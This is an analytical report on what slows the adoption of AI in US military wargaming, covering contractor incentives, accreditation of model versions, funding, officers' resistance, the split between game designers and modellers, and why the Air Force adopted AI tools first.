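Some providers have safeguards against this pressure. Federally funded research centres such as RAND can refuse a job if the sponsor compromises their objectivity. Wargamers at the Naval War College and the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory said they could push back because they do not report to their sponsors. GAO relied on the providers' own descriptions of these safeguards and did not measure how well they worked. The Joint Staff had no regular system for grading outside providers.

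One combatant command questioned whether an aerospace contractor was using a wargame it ran to promote systems it sold. An AI player could make such a suspicion harder to settle. If the contractor had also supplied the program that played the enemy, and the program kept attacking in the one way the contractor's missile could stop, the command could not easily tell whether the tactic was sound or designed to promote the missile.

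Officials from several organisations said they preferred government-developed or non-proprietary software because they could see how it worked and control the analysis. This preference is an obstacle to adopting AI, since the leading language models are commercial products. Even with full access to a model's internal numbers, an officer could not tell how it worked by reading them.

The government can still own the rest of the system, including the scenario, the instructions to the model, the combat data and the logs. It can also run the same game with models from two companies. The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to be able to reuse the simulated environments that contractors build during weapons programmes. This would save money and let someone other than the seller examine the environments.

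A provider's interest in automation depends on how the sponsor pays. Suppose a game takes 2,000 hours of work at $200 an hour, or $400,000. If AI cuts the work to 1,200 hours, a contractor who charges by the hour receives $240,000, while one with a fixed price still receives $400,000 for less work. GAO did not report which kind of contract is more common for wargames, so it is unclear how often providers lose revenue by working faster.

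### Approving a model that keeps changing

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is the fullest recent study of what slows the adoption of military AI. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, groups the barriers into technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units and human oversight. The case study is autonomous drones, so the shortages of batteries and factories do not apply to wargames. Steckler expects software to be simpler to build and spread than drones, but still to face technical limits, old habits and integration problems.

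An office that wants to use AI in a wargame may need separate permissions to buy the tool, to put it on a secure network, and to rely on its results. The third is called accreditation, and at the Pentagon the organisation that will use a simulation's results normally accredits the simulation for that purpose.

Accreditation suits a model that stays the same for years. If the checks take six months and the supplier releases a new version every three, the office will approve a version that is already two releases old. There appears to be no public figure for how long it takes to accredit an AI wargaming tool. An office could keep one version for a whole series of games, which would also make the games easier to compare. Or it could rerun a fixed set of old rulings on each new version, much as Epstein did with AI umpires, and have an expert review any that change.

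Steckler's drone cases show the drawbacks of both slow and fast approval. The US Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew in 2013 but did not get operational clearance until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet the next year, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give up the aircraft. Ukraine has cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and a Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, they simply stop using it.

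That approach works only if users notice the failure. A faulty drone crashes or misses its target, but users may see nothing wrong with a ruling that overstates a missile's range. A staff could reasonably follow Ukraine's example with a note-taking tool, because an analyst can check its notes against a recording. The same approach would be a poor way to approve software that helps choose the ships in a future fleet, because a mistake might go unnoticed for twenty years. Steckler makes a similar distinction for drones, accepting field tests for cheap, simple systems but asking for much closer scrutiny of complex ones.

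In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to its testing office's staff and 80 per cent to the office's budget. The office had recorded the faults in JSIMS before the Pentagon cancelled it. The cuts may not speed up approval, because tools will wait longer for any check the rules still require. If the rules no longer require one, officers will have less reason to trust the tools they receive. During fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, a US warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler.

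### Who pays after the trial?

Software needs funding every year, but the Pentagon funds much of its wargaming one game at a time. The Wargaming Incentive Fund, for example, spends 60 per cent of its money on contracts with research centres to design and run games, and reserves the rest for other costs such as travel. If an office used a $300,000 award to build an AI tool that cost $100,000 a year to maintain, four years of maintenance would cost $400,000, more than the tool itself, and the office would have to find that money elsewhere.

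An office may also struggle to show that the expense is worthwhile, because it cannot show how many hours AI has saved if it doesn't know how many a game takes. GAO asked 42 organisations what they had spent on wargames between 2017 and 2021. Seven gave no figures, and the others reported a total of at least $279 million, which GAO did not consider complete or reliable. The Pentagon does not require offices to track these costs, and the Joint Staff's gaming division could not separate the hours it spent on wargames from its other work.

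Funding arrangements can slow a project even when it has support from the top. The Pentagon's Replicator programme set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but it had no budget of its own and drew on the services' money. The services insisted on using their existing contract arrangements, although faster ones were available. By its deadline in August 2025, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones. Two officials who worked on it told Steckler that bureaucracy was a key reason, though a shortage of manufacturing capacity also contributed.

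The Pentagon has since changed its buying process. It abolished a notoriously slow system for setting requirements and put one executive in charge of each group of related programmes. Steckler warns that the old system at least made clear what the military needed. The Pentagon also lost about 8 per cent of its civilian workforce in 2025, so fewer people now have more work to do.

Procurement can be quick when a tool has an owner with money. Code Metal got its $80 million agreement for WarMatrix in less than a year. That is more than the roughly $56 million a year that the organisations in GAO's survey together reported spending on wargames, although that total was incomplete.

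### Do officers simply resist technology?

Many officers have been eager to use AI in wargames. The Marine Corps was looking for ways to do so by 2018, as Marine Corps Times reported, and is now running the Mindgame tournament. The Army War College is using language models to create detailed scenarios for a teaching game, according to its online journal, War Room (2026). Naval War College students have built their own tool. These efforts suggest that the military is willing to try AI, though they don't prove that senior officers will act on its results.

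Steckler describes a more complicated kind of resistance. From 2014 the US Army tried pairing its Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but it treated the drones mainly as a way to extend what pilots could see, and did not ask whether they called for a new way of fighting. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could. Some units deployed without their Shadows because they had better ways to find the enemy. The Army still kept the programme going until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron the best aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing.

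In that case the soldiers were right to reject the technology, and the institution should not have persisted with it. An outsider who only counted unused drones might have blamed the units for being old-fashioned. Someone watching a wargame could make the same mistake when players ignore an AI adviser. The players may be protecting their habits, or the advice may be bad, so someone has to check the advice before deciding which explanation is right.

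Senior officers can also have a stake in older equipment. In 2016 the general in charge of the Army's aviation centre argued against buying many more drones because they would start to take away from crewed aircraft. Wargaming software threatens few jobs as directly as drones threaten those of pilots, but its results can weaken the case for a weapon that a service favours. One programmer who regretted the loss of JWARS thought the services disliked it for that reason.

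Steckler proposes rewarding honest reports, including anonymous ones, from the people who use a system. A wargaming office could apply this by asking players after each game which of the software's suggestions they ignored and why.

### Game designers and modellers

Some of the strongest opposition to simulation and AI comes from people who run wargames for a living. Wargame designers build situations that give players difficult choices, and they learn largely by running games. Modellers build equations or software to calculate results, and they usually have training in mathematics or engineering. Both may work on the same game, but they have different ideas of what would improve it.

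An essay in War on the Rocks defends the designers' view that "in most cases, wargamers don't need more precision". It warns that AI and simulations can give results false precision, and compares criticising wargames for using too little data to criticising a historian for not using regression analysis.

In the essay's example, a carrier is under missile attack. An umpire thinks it has about a 40 per cent chance of surviving, and a simulation gives 37 per cent. The difference hardly matters if the sponsor wants to know what the admiral will do after losing the ship, because the umpire could just declare it sunk. But if the sponsor wants to know how many defensive missiles to buy, the umpire's guess is nearly useless, and even the simulation's figure needs checking against tests.

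Global 21 was closer to the second situation. Compton and colleagues write that the game's objectives required accurate combat results, so the Naval War College made simulation central to adjudication. That is compatible with the designers' argument, which covers most games but not all. The two professions could settle many of their disputes by agreeing on the sponsor's question before choosing tools.

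Officials told GAO that they often fill wargaming posts with operations research analysts and simulation specialists, so many people who run games already have training in modelling. They may adopt AI more quickly, but they may also be more inclined to treat questions about people as questions about numbers.

Influence has shifted between the two groups before. Americans for Responsible Innovation says that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of the 1960s, required computer simulations to reduce human subjectivity, and that the Pentagon went back to large games run by people after he left. The organisation also says, without giving figures, that the hobbyists who built up American defence wargaming are retiring and that their successors want digital tools. If it is right, opposition to software will weaken, but the Pentagon will also lose some of the people best able to recognise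 a badly designed game.

### What Horowitz's theory predicts

The "adoption-capacity theory" of Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, covers several of these barriers. As Steckler summarises it, Horowitz argues that how fast a military adopts a technology depends on how much money is needed and how much the organisation has to change to use the technology widely.

For wargames, the theory predicts that cheap tools will spread quickly if people can keep their jobs and routines. An expensive tool that fits existing routines should appear first in a service with money to spend. A cheap reform may still take years if it requires many offices to change how they work. The table applies the theory to four cases, with rough estimates of cost and amount of change.

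| Case | Money needed | Organisational change needed | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting scenarios and taking notes with a language model | Little | Little | Some practitioners now call it normal |
| Connecting existing simulations and language models in WarMatrix | Much | Some | The Air Force has used it in a game for its leaders |
| A common format for records of games | Little | Much | GAO's recommendation is still open |
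| One campaign model for all the services | Much | Much | The Pentagon cancelled JWARS in 2010 |

The pattern fits the theory, but it is easy to fit a theory to known results. A prediction about something that hasn't happened yet would be a better test. The theory implies that AI note-takers will become routine before AI umpires, even if the umpires are just as reliable, because officers would give up authority to an umpire but only a chore to a note-taker.

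Horowitz's theory also does not address whether a military is right to adopt something. The Army found the money for its Apache and Shadow units and reorganised them, but still ended up with a poor combination. The theory can help explain why an office has not adopted an AI red player, but somebody still has to find out whether the player is any good.

### Why did the Air Force move first?

The American services all buy and approve software under broadly similar rules, yet the Air Force has gone further than the others. Shared barriers may have slowed every service, but they cannot explain the differences between them.

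| Service | Public example of AI in its wargaming | GAO's recommendation on training and qualifications |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | WarMatrix, in a game for the service's leaders | Implemented |
| Navy | Test of AI analysis in Global 21 | Implemented |
| Marine Corps | Mindgame tournament, now in progress | Open |
| Army | Scenarios for a teaching game at the Army War College | Open |
| Space Force | Interest in WarMatrix | Implemented |

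Staff shortages do not explain the order in which organisations have adopted AI. The Naval War College tested AI in a major game even though it was turning away most requests for its help, while the Center for Army Analysis said it had enough staff, but there is no public example of it running a comparable test. Staffing may still explain why many combatant commands, which often lack dedicated wargamers, have done less.

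The Air Force, Navy and Space Force have all set standards for their wargamers. Better-trained staff may have helped the Air Force and the Navy, but the Space Force has no known AI wargame of its own, and the Marine Corps has started Mindgame while GAO's recommendation to it remains open. The Air Force's standards probably came too late to matter much, because GAO recorded them in December 2025, only three months before the service used WarMatrix with its leaders.

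Holding regular games is not enough to ensure adoption either. The Air Force runs a large game every year, so it can reuse the same software. But the Space Force has regular games too. It inherited the Schriever Wargame, a series about conflict in space that has run in most years since 2001.

Funding is a better explanation. The Air Force programme has received tens of millions of dollars, while the Army needed extra funding even for its planned wargaming courses. The Air Force also had a suitable simulation to build on, AFSIM, which its research laboratory manages. Air combat is easier to measure and model than a battalion's will to fight. The Navy's experience is consistent with this, because its simulation in Global 21 dealt with finding and tracking ships.

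The Air Force also has one official in charge of this work. Losey reports that Eliahu Niewood directs both its studies and analysis office and its Integrated Capabilities Office, which helps to set priorities for modernisation. Niewood can therefore connect the people who want answers with the people who build the tools, which the Pentagon as a whole has struggled to do since Robert Work's memoranda of 2015. But the Naval War College considers its analysts independent because they do not report to their sponsors. If the Air Force's analysts find that a new aircraft performs badly in a wargame, they may have to tell the person responsible for planning to buy it.
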